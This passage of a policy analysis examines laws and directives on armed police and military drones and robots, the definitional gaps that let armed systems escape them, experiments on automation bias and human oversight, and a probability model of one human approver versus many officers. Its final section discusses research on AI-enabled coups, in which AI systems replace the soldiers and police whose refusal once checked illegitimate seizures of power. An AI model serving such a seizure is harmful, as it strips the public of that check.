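The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own defense bill on June 5, the day of Trump's order. Section 1513 would direct the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, and to set "risk-informed requirements" for approval, testing, human involvement and several other matters. The summary in the committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* does not specify how much human involvement the Pentagon must require, so the department could satisfy the section with a weaker rule than the current one.

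The House text is broader than the directive in that it covers AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, as well as the weapons themselves. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for a similar change because software that combines sensor data and selects targets can matter more than the drone that fires. At the courthouse, such a rule could cover a program that picked out people for soldiers to spray.

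Section 1501 of the House bill would create a Pentagon program for reporting and correcting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

| Text | Could the Army use the courthouse robots? | Who could make exceptions? | Who would learn of a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, after the senior review | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, for the review | Mainly Pentagon officials; a separate law concerns notice of waivers |
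| Slotkin's bill | Yes, since the weapon is not meant to kill | The Secretary of Defense | Unclear |
| Gillibrand's bill | Uncertain, because of the non-lethal exception | Congress, by joint resolution | Unclear, but Congress would get notice of high-consequence uses |
| Senate committee draft | Probably, if soldiers could supervise and stop them | Unclear; it might keep the directive's waiver | Officials with access to the incident repository |
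| House committee draft | The Pentagon would decide | The Pentagon would decide | The Pentagon's incident program |

The table considers each text alone. Other law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, could still prevent the deployment.

### Agencies outside the Pentagon

None of these texts would bind the Department of Homeland Security or a police department. U.S. Customs and Border Protection could put the same robots at the courthouse without approval from the three Pentagon officials and, even under Gillibrand's bill, without a vote in Congress. The bill would hold soldiers to a stricter rule on autonomous weapons than the federal officers who are more likely to police a protest.

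Trump's June memorandum is also addressed to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but it contains no human-judgment standard for that department. Congress could fix this by applying the Senate's proposed duties to every federal agency that uses armed machines, but it would have to replace references to the law of war with the law on police use of force.

### The final defense bill

Before the Senate committee met, Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected the bill's base text to include her limits, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement. The principle also had some support in the administration. Vice President JD Vance had urged Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision-makers in war. In October the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, was still urging Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military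 Use of AI* to include strong limits in the final version.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a draft of the final bill dated December 8, includes sections on autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and on deputy directors for the operational testing office. It is unclear whether negotiators kept the Senate's duties of supervision, termination and record-keeping, the House's instruction to update the directive, or a combination of the two.

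## How legal definitions let armed systems through

An agency or company can often use an armed machine without breaking a rule on such machines, because a definition in the rule leaves out the weapon, the machine or the person operating it. Six rules each have at least one such gap: the North Dakota and Illinois laws, San Francisco's 2022 robot policy, Section 363 of the federal aviation act, California's vetoed AB 2681 and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

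### "Lethal"

North Dakota's ban on police drones "armed with any lethal weapons" still lets police arm drones with rubber bullets, Tasers and pepper spray, as Route Fifty's *North Dakota* (2015) pointed out. Rick Becker, the law's sponsor, tried again in 2019 with the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1231*, which would have banned "any lethal, less lethal, or nonlethal weapons". He included both "less lethal" and "nonlethal" because police tend to use the first term and legislators the second, according to committee minutes from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2019). He also offered to delete the word "lethal" and leave a ban on all weapons, but the legislature adopted neither version.

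Deleting the word is simpler, but then a police department could argue that pepper spray is a tool, not a weapon. Illinois avoids that argument by naming the common weapons and ending the list with "any other lethal or non-lethal weapon".

A law can also define both "lethal" and "less than lethal" weapons and leave a gap between them. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025), which amended the drone law and extended it to robots, defines a lethal weapon as one "designed to cause serious bodily injury or death" and a less-than-lethal weapon as one that creates no substantial risk of either when used by a trained person. An explosive charge made for opening doors fits neither definition, because it is not designed to hurt anyone but could easily kill a person behind the door.

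### "Drone" and "robot"

The Illinois ban stops police from putting pepper spray on drones but not on wheeled robots, because the Illinois General Assembly defined a drone as "any aerial vehicle that does not carry a human operator". San Francisco's 2022 clause appears in a section on ground robots, so it does not cover drones. The San Francisco Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Proposed Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* covers them with a separate rule that drones "shall not be equipped with weapons of any kind".

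A definition can also depend on how people control the machine. California's AB 481 requires a public vote on certain police equipment, which the San Francisco Police Department lists as including "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles". A robot that drives itself is arguably not "remotely piloted", so an unarmed one might not need a vote. If it carried a gun, the list's separate item for weaponized vehicles should still cover it.

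North Dakota has the opposite problem. Its 2025 act defines a robot as a machine that operates "in whole or in part autonomously", which may exclude a bomb-disposal robot that an officer steers the whole time, like the one used in the Dallas killing. If so, the act's limits on lethal robots do not apply to it, and a sheriff could use one to kill subject only to the ordinary law of deadly force.

### "Equipped with a weapon"

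Section 363 ("equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon") and AB 2681 ("equipped or mounted with a weapon") both describe what the machine carries, so neither clearly covers ramming.

AB 2681 also defined a weapon as a device "specifically designed" to threaten, incapacitate, kill or gravely injure a person. A mining charge is designed to break rock, so a lawyer could dispute whether one on a robot's arm was a weapon. The bill listed "explosive devices", but only as examples of things designed for use against people.

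Under San Francisco's policy, a tool bought for one job can become available for another. Two items in the San Francisco Police Department's inventory are pan disrupters, the robot attachments that Oakland's police said they could load with live rounds in an emergency. The policy describes them only as bomb-disposal tools, but it groups them with door-breaching explosives and authorizes the whole group for "encounters with barricaded suspects, active shooter, and hostage rescue". The ban on deadly force by robots still applies, so officers could not use a disrupter to kill a gunman, though the policy is less clear about using one to knock him down. It also states that the department has no weaponized vehicles "of any kind", which is true only if a disrupter does not count as a weapon.

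A New York City bill from 2021 addressed this gap by regulating how police use a robot as well as what they attach to it. The bill was only fifteen lines long, according to Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*. It would have barred city police from using a robot "armed with any weapon" or using any robot in a manner "substantially likely to cause death or serious physical injury". The second ban would have covered the Dallas bomb and probably a high-speed collision, but not a blow that only bruised. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the bill as a model.

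### "Law enforcement agency"

The Illinois ban applies only to agencies "of this State or a political subdivision of this State" that have a legal duty to keep order and enforce criminal laws. It does not cover federal officers, private companies or most school officials. The 2026 Illinois bill on private drones would add any "private person or entity", but not federal officers.

The ban applies to an agency "operating a drone", so a police department that hires a company to fly one could argue that the company is the operator. North Dakota's wording is better because it forbids an agency to "authorize the use of" certain machines, and a department that hires an armed drone has surely authorized its use. Neither phrase would cover a school that hires the company without involving the police.

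San Francisco's June 2026 draft order on drones also leaves some room for contractors. It provides that sworn officers "should", not "must", operate the drones, although only authorized members of the department may use them.

Federal rules have similar limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones abroad.

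### "Autonomous"

Suppose a drone's software searches a crowd, picks out one man and waits for a soldier to click "approve". The drone is not autonomous under Directive 3000.09, because it cannot attack "without further intervention by an operator". Approving the software's choice presumably counts as selecting the target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from the Pentagon's senior review.

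The Department of Defense limited this exemption from review to weapons "without any modes of operation" in which they are meant to work autonomously. A drone that can either wait for approval or fire by itself therefore needs the review, even if soldiers plan to use only the setting that waits for approval. The department's procurement rules must also require officials to document why a weapon does not need the review.

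An operator may also select a group instead of a person, which creates a problem if the group breaks up. Just Security describes drones launched at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may search for each tank individually. A crowd scatters much faster. An operator who selected "the people throwing bottles" might leave a drone to follow them as they mixed with everyone else.

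North Dakota's 2025 act regulates how a weapon is activated, without relying on a category of autonomous weapons. Police may use a drone or robot to deploy a less-than-lethal weapon only if the weapon is "controlled remotely and cannot be activated autonomously". "Remotely" means "directly controlled by human action and decisions". Before the act, state law did not require a person to decide when a police drone released pepper spray. Both chambers passed the bill with no votes against it, and Counsel Stack's *North Dakota § 29-29.4-05* (2026) reprints the rule as part of the current code.

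Of the six rules, only this one requires a person to release the weapon, but that person need not have chosen the target or looked at it for any length of time.

### Emergency clauses

An exception for emergencies can cover nearly every case where anyone would want to use an armed machine. North Dakota bans lethal weapons on robots, except to prevent an "imminent and substantial risk of serious bodily injury or death" when an officer could lawfully use lethal force. Police may already shoot under roughly those conditions, so the ban mainly adds procedural requirements. A person must control the weapon, and the department must have a policy naming who can authorize force and must document that it met the act's requirements.

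The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* objects to rules of this kind, arguing that police focus on who may authorize a weapon instead of whether they should use it. The criticism is fair for lethal ground robots. North Dakota's older ban on lethal drones has no emergency exception.

The Illinois Attorney General advises police that they must not arm drones "even when the drone usage would otherwise be allowed". Read alone, one clause of the Illinois act might seem to override this weapons ban in a hostage crisis. It begins "This Act does not prohibit the use of a drone" and lists situations that include the need for swift action to prevent imminent harm to life. The Attorney General's reading is better, because the clause covers when police may fly drones, while the ban covers what those drones may carry. Legislators could have made this clear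 by starting the ban with the words "Even in an emergency".

AB 2681 had a safer emergency clause, because it would have let officials use an armed robot only against property, and only during an "imminent, deadly threat to human life."

### One drone under six rules

Suppose a city police department hires a company to find a suspect in a park. The company's drone searches by itself, marks a man on the screen and hovers. An employee in another state presses a button, and the drone pepper-sprays the man. Assume an officer standing there could lawfully have sprayed him by hand.

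| Rule | Does it allow the spraying? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota law (as amended in 2025) | Yes | Pepper spray is less than lethal and a person releases it. The department must first have a policy on who may authorize force. |
| Illinois act | Probably not | It bans any "chemical agent or irritant" on a police drone. The department could argue that the company is the operator. |
| San Francisco's 2022 policy | Its robot clause does not forbid it | The clause covers ground robots and deadly force. The department would still need approval for the drone under AB 481. |
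| Section 363 | Probably | Pepper spray is probably not a "dangerous weapon". |
| AB 2681 (vetoed) | No | It applied to any person and named chemical irritants. The company might have been exempt if it had developed the drone under a Pentagon contract. |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | It does not apply | It binds only the Defense Department. If the Army hired the company, the drone would probably be semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. |

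The two rules that would probably stop the drone apply because they name the chemical, regardless of what the employee in the other state saw or decided.

Small changes to the machine or its use would change some of the answers. If the drone sprayed the man unless the employee pressed "stop", North Dakota would forbid it, and the other five answers would stay the same. If the company put the system on wheels, the Illinois ban would no longer apply. If the employee flew the drone into the man instead of spraying him, the Illinois act and AB 2681 would probably allow it, since the drone would carry no weapon. North Dakota would require a policy on the use of force but might not require a human to steer the drone into him, because its rule on human control applies to deploying a weapon.

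### Words that cover too much

Legislators could close most of these gaps by banning any robot that carries anything dangerous, but that would also stop useful work. Bomb-disposal robots can carry a pan disrupter, which fires a shotgun shell, so a ban on robots with "any weapon" might force a technician to walk up to a suspicious package. The Policing Project's *Accountability*, part of a model framework for police robots, lists bomb disposal as a widely accepted use.

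Most drafters have responded with an exception for bomb disposal. AB 2681 allowed "disrupter technology" for disposing of explosives, and for training and testing. North Dakota's exception is looser. It lets police use a robot armed with a lethal weapon against something that might explode, or against any other inanimate object that poses "an immediate threat to public safety or property". That could include a car heading toward a crowd, even with a driver inside.

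Door-breaching tools are harder to deal with because police use them on buildings that contain people. San Francisco's policy says that without explosives, officers must use rams or hydraulic tools while standing in the doorway, where someone inside may shoot them. AB 2681's exception for destroying property would have applied in a hostage crisis, but not when police were serving a warrant on a fortified house and nobody was in deadly danger yet.

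Distraction devices, such as flash-bang grenades, caused the most trouble. The police chiefs opposed AB 2681 partly because it seemed to cover flash-bangs, which, in the San Francisco policy's words, "temporarily stun, distract, and disperse people". SB 93 avoided the problem only by exempting all government officials. North Dakota's solution is more useful. Police there can use a robot to deliver a flash-bang if a person releases it, assuming the device meets the definition of less than lethal.

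### What a tighter clause would define

A better rule would be based on harm, because a list of weapons will always miss something. EFF wants a ban on all bodily harm by police drones and robots, including collisions. The New York City bill's phrase about the manner of use could do this if legislators lowered its threshold from serious injury to any injury. A bomb technician could then use a disrupter on an abandoned suitcase, and the deputies in Sacramento could use their magnet, if neither was likely to hurt anyone, but an explosive charge on a door with a man behind it would count as force against him.

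The Policing Project's *Police Robots* uses "robots" to mean both ground and aerial machines. AB 2681 covered machines that act on commands, on sensor data "or a combination of those", so police could not escape the rule by making a robot more or less autonomous.

The law should cover any person who uses an armed system, with no general exemption for officials or contractors. A state cannot reliably apply such a law to federal officers, so Congress would have to pass its own.

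North Dakota's phrase "cannot be activated autonomously" is a good start on requiring a human act, because it seems to rule out a machine with an automatic setting that police promise not to use. But the clause should also require the operator to see each person and decide whether to use force against them individually, so that nobody can approve force against a group.

None of the six rules sets a minimum time for the operator to decide. Directive 3000.09 limits the length of an attack, but only to what the commander and operator intended. An operator can have too little time to decide, if the software allows only a second to answer, or can approve force so early that the facts change before the machine acts. No single minimum would work for both a school shooting and a siege, but a clause can require the machine to wait as long as the operator needs and can make approvals expire quickly.

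A state that wanted to ban force by machines, with an exception for barricaded gunmen, could put these parts together as follows:

> No person, including public officials and anyone working for them, may use an uncrewed machine on land, on water or in the air in a way likely to injure or incapacitate anyone. This applies whether the machine follows commands, responds to sensors or does both. However, a trained officer may use such a machine to deliver less-lethal force to an armed person who is behind a barricade and poses an imminent threat to life. The officer must see that person through a live view, decide to use force against them and release it by a separate act each time. The machine must be unable to release force without that act and must wait for it indefinitely. An approval expires after ten seconds, or immediately if the officer loses sight of the person.

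The ten-second figure is arbitrary, and a legislature should test it with police before adopting it. The clause would forbid the spraying in the park, because the employee is not an officer and the man is not behind a barricade. The clause would allow the tear-gas robot that Governor Newsom defended when he vetoed AB 2681. It would prohibit the Florida school drones, whose pilots work for a company, unless legislators wrote a second exception for them. EFF would probably reject even the first exception, fearing that police would describe more and more people as barricaded. A legislature could limit that risk by defining a barricade as a building or vehicle that the person refuses to leave, which would exclude a line of protesters behind a fence.

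## Whether human supervisors stop machines: the experiments

A law that requires an officer to approve each use of force assumes that the officer will refuse when the machine is wrong. Military crews have trusted machines both too much and too little. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot missile batteries killed three friendly airmen, partly because crews habitually relied on the automatic settings (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). Their overreliance is an example of automation bias. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their computer's correct identification of it as civilian (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). That crew showed *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's good advice in favor of one's own judgment.

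### Planes, cadets and a random robot

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, published in a journal in 2024, involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a plane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a randomly right or wrong recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. They changed it 23 percent of the time.

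People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch their answers on the AI's advice. The estimated chance was 20 percent among those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make a police operator more trusting. Skill at the task also helped people keep their own answers. But switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

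Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the plane against a guide, wrong advice from the AI changed an estimated 8 percent of the cadets' answers and 18 percent of the public's. The cadets also paid attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, which made little difference to the public.

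The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the cadets' greater skill and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain it, but the study could not prove that, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and so had no reason to switch.

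Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Their participants watched eight pictures flash by, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to recall which symbol one of them had carried. A robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they decided whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and 67 percent of the time in an online one with 423. Disagreement from the robot lowered their accuracy from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online.

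In both the plane and the missile experiments, people gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that order as a safeguard against automation bias. This safeguard was not enough for Holbrook's participants, who had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion, whereas the cadets could check. An officer who can look again at live video of a man's hands can check too, but one who sees only a label reading "armed" is closer to Holbrook's participants. A law on human approval should therefore require that officers have the video.

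Holbrook's participants were not soldiers, and the researchers did not try to copy real targeting. But the participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests they hesitated to kill even in a simulation.

### Soldiers and police

Professionals do not always defer to machines. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would do great harm to bystanders. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with two colleagues. Participants approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers supplied the information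 than when the AI did, but more detailed information closed the gap.

Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated warnings about automation bias without testing them. His results are good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but weaker evidence that they catch errors, because a person could trust the AI slightly less than a human analyst and still approve bad strikes recommended by both.

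Participants in other military studies were also skeptical of machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often doubted its moral authority, and none reported following it blindly. The Australian Army Research Centre found that people in realistic simulations of lethal-force decisions may give an AI system's data no weight. An operator who ignores the machine will not repeat its mistakes, but will also miss a correct warning that someone is a bystander.

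The police evidence is less encouraging. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches, each with a random similarity score. They judged the faces with high scores to look more like the criminal, and 74 percent picked somebody as the criminal, although all three people were innocent. In trials in London, officers judged a live face-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. The EU's requirement that two people confirm such a match would help less if both saw the same score first.

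Supervision fails partly because people may struggle with the same cases as the machine. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test questions, unrelated to force, on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, but by only 5 points when it was wrong, a gain that could have been chance.

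Participants in these experiments faced no consequences for refusing. A cadet who rejected the AI's advice, for example, did not have to explain the decision to a sergeant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overruling a machine not harm a person's career, and that agencies require written reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing with it. Kahn and colleagues point out that supervision can also fail when procedures require personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the fault lies with the commanders who wrote the procedures, and training the operators will not fix it.

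### Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021; journal version 2022) examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restricted only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency could avoid them by having an employee rubber-stamp the results. Others relied on officials' discretion to overrule the machine. The strictest required "meaningful" oversight but did not define the term.

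Green concluded that most research contradicts the assumption behind all these policies that people can reliably correct a machine. American judges, for example, often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, but typically in harmful ways. They detain more people than the software recommends and are often harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same score. Green acknowledged an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

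He also argued that oversight rules can make matters worse. The promise of a human check gives lawmakers a "false sense of security", so they approve systems they should reject. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a low-level operator instead of the officials who chose the system. San Francisco's supervisors may have followed this pattern, though nobody can show that the safeguard changed any votes. In November 2022, they voted unanimously to require a senior officer's approval for lethal robots and then approved the robots.

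Green's argument needs some adjustment for weapons. He was mostly concerned with the accuracy of decisions, so a human who wrongly overrules a machine counts against oversight. When machines use force, a wrongful refusal is often less harmful than a wrongful shot. Even a mediocre supervisor who must approve every shot will block some of the machine's wrongful shots, and can't add any if they can only say no. But in an emergency such as a hostage-taking, a wrongful refusal can also kill.

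This reply works only if the alternative is a machine that fires by itself. If the alternative is no armed machine, a rule that makes legislators comfortable with buying one could lead to more people being hurt, even if the supervisor stops half the errors. Green's objection is therefore strongest against laws that use human approval as the reason to permit a weapon.

Later work has partly accepted his criticism. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a study whose participants were told that people cannot make accurate AI systems more accurate. The study aimed to find out which goals overseers could achieve. Kahn and colleagues are more optimistic, because their cadets made fewer errors than the public. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as an organizational matter that includes training on cases where the machine is known to be wrong.

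Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. California's AB 481 requires a public vote on police robots, but it does not require evidence that operators catch mistakes. To get that evidence, a city could have its police department send operators false alerts during trials and publish how many they approved.

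### Distance from the victim and the commander

Rick Becker in North Dakota and Hillary Ronen in San Francisco both feared that distance would make it easier to hurt people. The best-known evidence on this question comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962, most of them at Yale University. An experimenter told each participant to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner" who made mistakes. The shocks were fake and the learner was usually an actor. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 44 percent continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

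| Arrangement | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, not crying out | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves a telephone number and goes away | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter goes away and leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
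| Somebody else gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |

(In the last three versions, the learner was in another room and cried out.)

Obedience fell as the victim came closer, but it also fell when the experimenter left. Remote control could therefore make operators more likely to obey by weakening their sympathy for the person on the screen, or less likely to obey by weakening the commander's influence over them. Which effect is stronger depends on where the operator is. A police drone pilot in a command center is far from the protester and may be a few steps from a supervisor, which resembles the arrangement in which 25 of 40 participants obeyed. An officer on the street is close to the protester and may be out of the commander's sight.

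The last row of the table shows that almost everyone continued when somebody else pressed the switch. An operator who clicks "approve" and leaves the machine to aim and fire may also feel like a minor participant, although the operator, unlike Milgram's reader, would be giving the final permission.

These comparisons are rough because many participants suspected the shocks were fake, and recordings show that the experimenter often pressed people harder than the published script allowed. Milgram also varied whether participants could hear or touch the victim, but he did not test a close-up video of the victim. Such a video may restore some of the sympathy that distance removes.

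Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) write in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* that ethical objections now rule out a direct repetition of Milgram's experiments, so they used a virtual victim. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) ended their experiment at 150 volts. In the standard role, 36 of 40 participants went that far. The results partly supported the idea that people obey less if they have taught the learner, and so dealt with the victim, before the shocks begin.

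There is less evidence from working drone crews. The casualty figures from Haiti cannot show whether distance made the pilots more or less obedient, because nobody has published a count of the strikes they refused.

### Four drones to a pilot

Distance also lets one person operate several machines. In September 2025 the FAA allowed a single Las Vegas police pilot to oversee up to four Skydio drones at once. Player and Stoltz, in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, an article on Skydio's website, write that by March 2026 the FAA had approved 12 more police and sheriff's departments, including those of New York City and San Francisco. They describe a "streamlined process" for such waivers, while according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, the FAA reviews requests case by case. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reported that in private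 security, one company's pilots may fly six drones at a time.

Many more police departments could seek these waivers. Between April 2025 and February 2026, the FAA cleared more than 1,000 public safety agencies to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, according to DroneXL. It had granted 976 such waivers in the previous seven years.

The police waivers are for camera drones. Player and Stoltz write that the FAA asks how one pilot can supervise several aircraft without making flight less safe. Skydio's answer is software that steers the drones, a screen that shows all their video, and buttons that pause or recall the whole fleet. These features may be enough to prevent collisions, but deciding whether to hurt someone takes a different kind of attention.

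Suppose a department armed four such drones with pepper spray and flew them over a protest under one officer's supervision. If each drone's software proposed spraying one person a minute, the officer would have to judge four proposals a minute, with 15 seconds for each. If switching screens and finding the person took five seconds, the officer would have ten left to decide, the longer of the two time limits that Horowitz and Kahn gave people to identify a picture of a plane.

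Suppose the software was wrong about one person in ten, or 24 people an hour. If bad advice swayed the officer as often as it swayed the West Point cadets, about two people an hour would be wrongly sprayed. At the public's rate, it would be about four, and at the rate in Holbrook's laboratory experiment, about 14. The number of proposals and the error rate are invented, and the experiments involved different tasks, so these figures show only how quickly small failures could add up.

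The officer would also be looking away from each drone for 45 seconds of every minute. With a human in the loop, the other three drones would wait, but with a human on the loop they could spray people while nobody was watching. Limiting each officer to one armed drone would solve that problem and give the officer a full minute for each proposal, but it would remove the saving in staff. Player and Stoltz promote multi-drone flight as a way to expand "without the need to proportionally increase staffing".

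The Army has already saved far more labor in choosing targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Shereshevsky worries that finding targets so easily could weaken restraint. Armies leave many lawful targets alone, partly because they cannot attack them all, and he argues that AI could remove that limit even if every strike is legal. Police likewise ignore many minor offenses at a protest because they have too few officers, and one officer with four drones could deal with more of them.

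## Whether one required human replaces many who could refuse

Even an operator who caught every software mistake would be only one person, and how well human control serves its political purpose depends on how many people a ruler must persuade.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, that people who seize power have needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems that do the same work would remove that need. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025), a law review article, adds that a ruler also depends on ordinary workers, whose resistance can make a coup less profitable. Anthropic makes the same argument in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. It wants Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required,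 and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

Today's police drones cannot handcuff anyone or search a house, so no government could yet police a city without officers. But if drones with tear gas can clear the streets, a government can do without the officers most likely to refuse that job.

### One night in Seoul

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent special forces to the National Assembly, reportedly to keep lawmakers from revoking the decree. According to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025), a colonel refused the forces' helicopters entry to Seoul's airspace three times because the mission had no clear objectives. The troops arrived more than 40 minutes late. A brigade commander withheld live ammunition from his troops and told them to avoid contact with civilians. Semafor's *South Korea’s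 military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) quotes a general who defied an order to drag lawmakers out of the building because it was "clearly an illegal act". At about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, which was over by dawn.

Many soldiers did obey, and some stormed the Assembly, as The Asia Business Daily's *Min Hyungbae* points out. The operation still failed because it needed speed and coordination, and enough people withheld them.

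The colonel's example supports requiring a single human's approval, since the helicopters needed his permission and his refusal delayed them. But they eventually got through, and the delay helped only because lawmakers and citizens used the time and other officers were also holding back.

### Six hundred officers or one approver

Suppose a ruler orders the police to break up a lawful protest. The operation needs 600 of the city's 1,000 officers, and each refuses with a probability of one half, whatever the others do. On average 500 officers obey, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 would be extraordinary. The chance that at least 600 obey is

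[C(1000, 600) + C(1000, 601) + … + C(1000, 1000)] / 2^1000 ≈ 0.00000000014,

where C(1000, 600) is the number of ways to choose 600 officers from 1,000. The operation would go ahead about once in seven billion attempts.

Now suppose the ruler has enough armed machines to do the work, and the law requires one person to approve their use of force. This person also refuses with a probability of one half, but the ruler can replace anyone who refuses. With three candidates, the operation fails only if all three refuse, so it goes ahead with a probability of 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5 percent. With ten candidates, the probability is 99.9 percent.

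The comparison depends on how many people find the order repugnant. The operation needs 60 percent of the force, so it fails if more than 40 percent refuse. If each officer has a 45 percent chance of refusing, the operation goes ahead less than once in a thousand attempts. If that chance is 35 percent, it goes ahead more than 99.9 percent of the time, whereas a single approver whom the ruler could not replace would still stop 35 percent of such operations. A large force is therefore a better check than one person on orders that about half the force would refuse, but a worse one on orders that only a minority would refuse.

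### When officers decide together

Real officers do not decide independently, because they hear the same orders and news and watch each other. In The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders*, a former officer of the Special Warfare Command suggests that the orders in Seoul probably struck young soldiers as "a juvenile political act". If so, many of them refused for the same reason.

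A simple way to model this is to assume that, with probability *c*, a common influence such as a broadcast by a trusted general decides for everyone, and all obey or all refuse with equal probability. Otherwise each person decides alone, as before. The chance that the operation goes ahead is then *c*/2 plus (1 − *c*) times the earlier figure. The same formula works for the three candidates.

| Chance of a common influence | At least 600 of 1,000 officers obey | One of three candidates approves |
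|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 7 billion | 87.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 87% |
| 10% | 5% | 84% |
| 50% | 25% | 69% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Even a 1 percent chance of a common influence raises the first figure from one in seven billion to one in 200. The original figure is tiny because of the assumption of independence, so it is not a sound estimate for a real police force.

A large gap remains at 10 percent, but it depends on another assumption, that the ruler can replace an approver but not several hundred officers. If everyone decides alone, the ruler would have to ask about 1,240 people to have the same 87.5 percent chance of finding 600 willing officers. A government with large reserves or a loyal militia could do that, but it would take time and be hard to keep secret, whereas asking three people is easy. The ruler would also not pick the three at random, and a force of 1,000 almost certainly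 includes at least one person who will approve anything.

### What the lone approver lacks

When many people refuse, the public can see it. Citizens outside the Assembly in Seoul livestreamed the night's events on their phones, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025). If one operator refuses in a closed control room, a replacement could take over within minutes and nobody outside would know.

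Refusal also spreads, because an officer who sees colleagues stand back learns that refusing is possible and that others will share the consequences. Obedience can spread in the same way, which is one reason the common influence in the table works in both directions. An approver working alone has no colleagues to copy, and even 20 operators might not know what the others had done if they sat in separate rooms.

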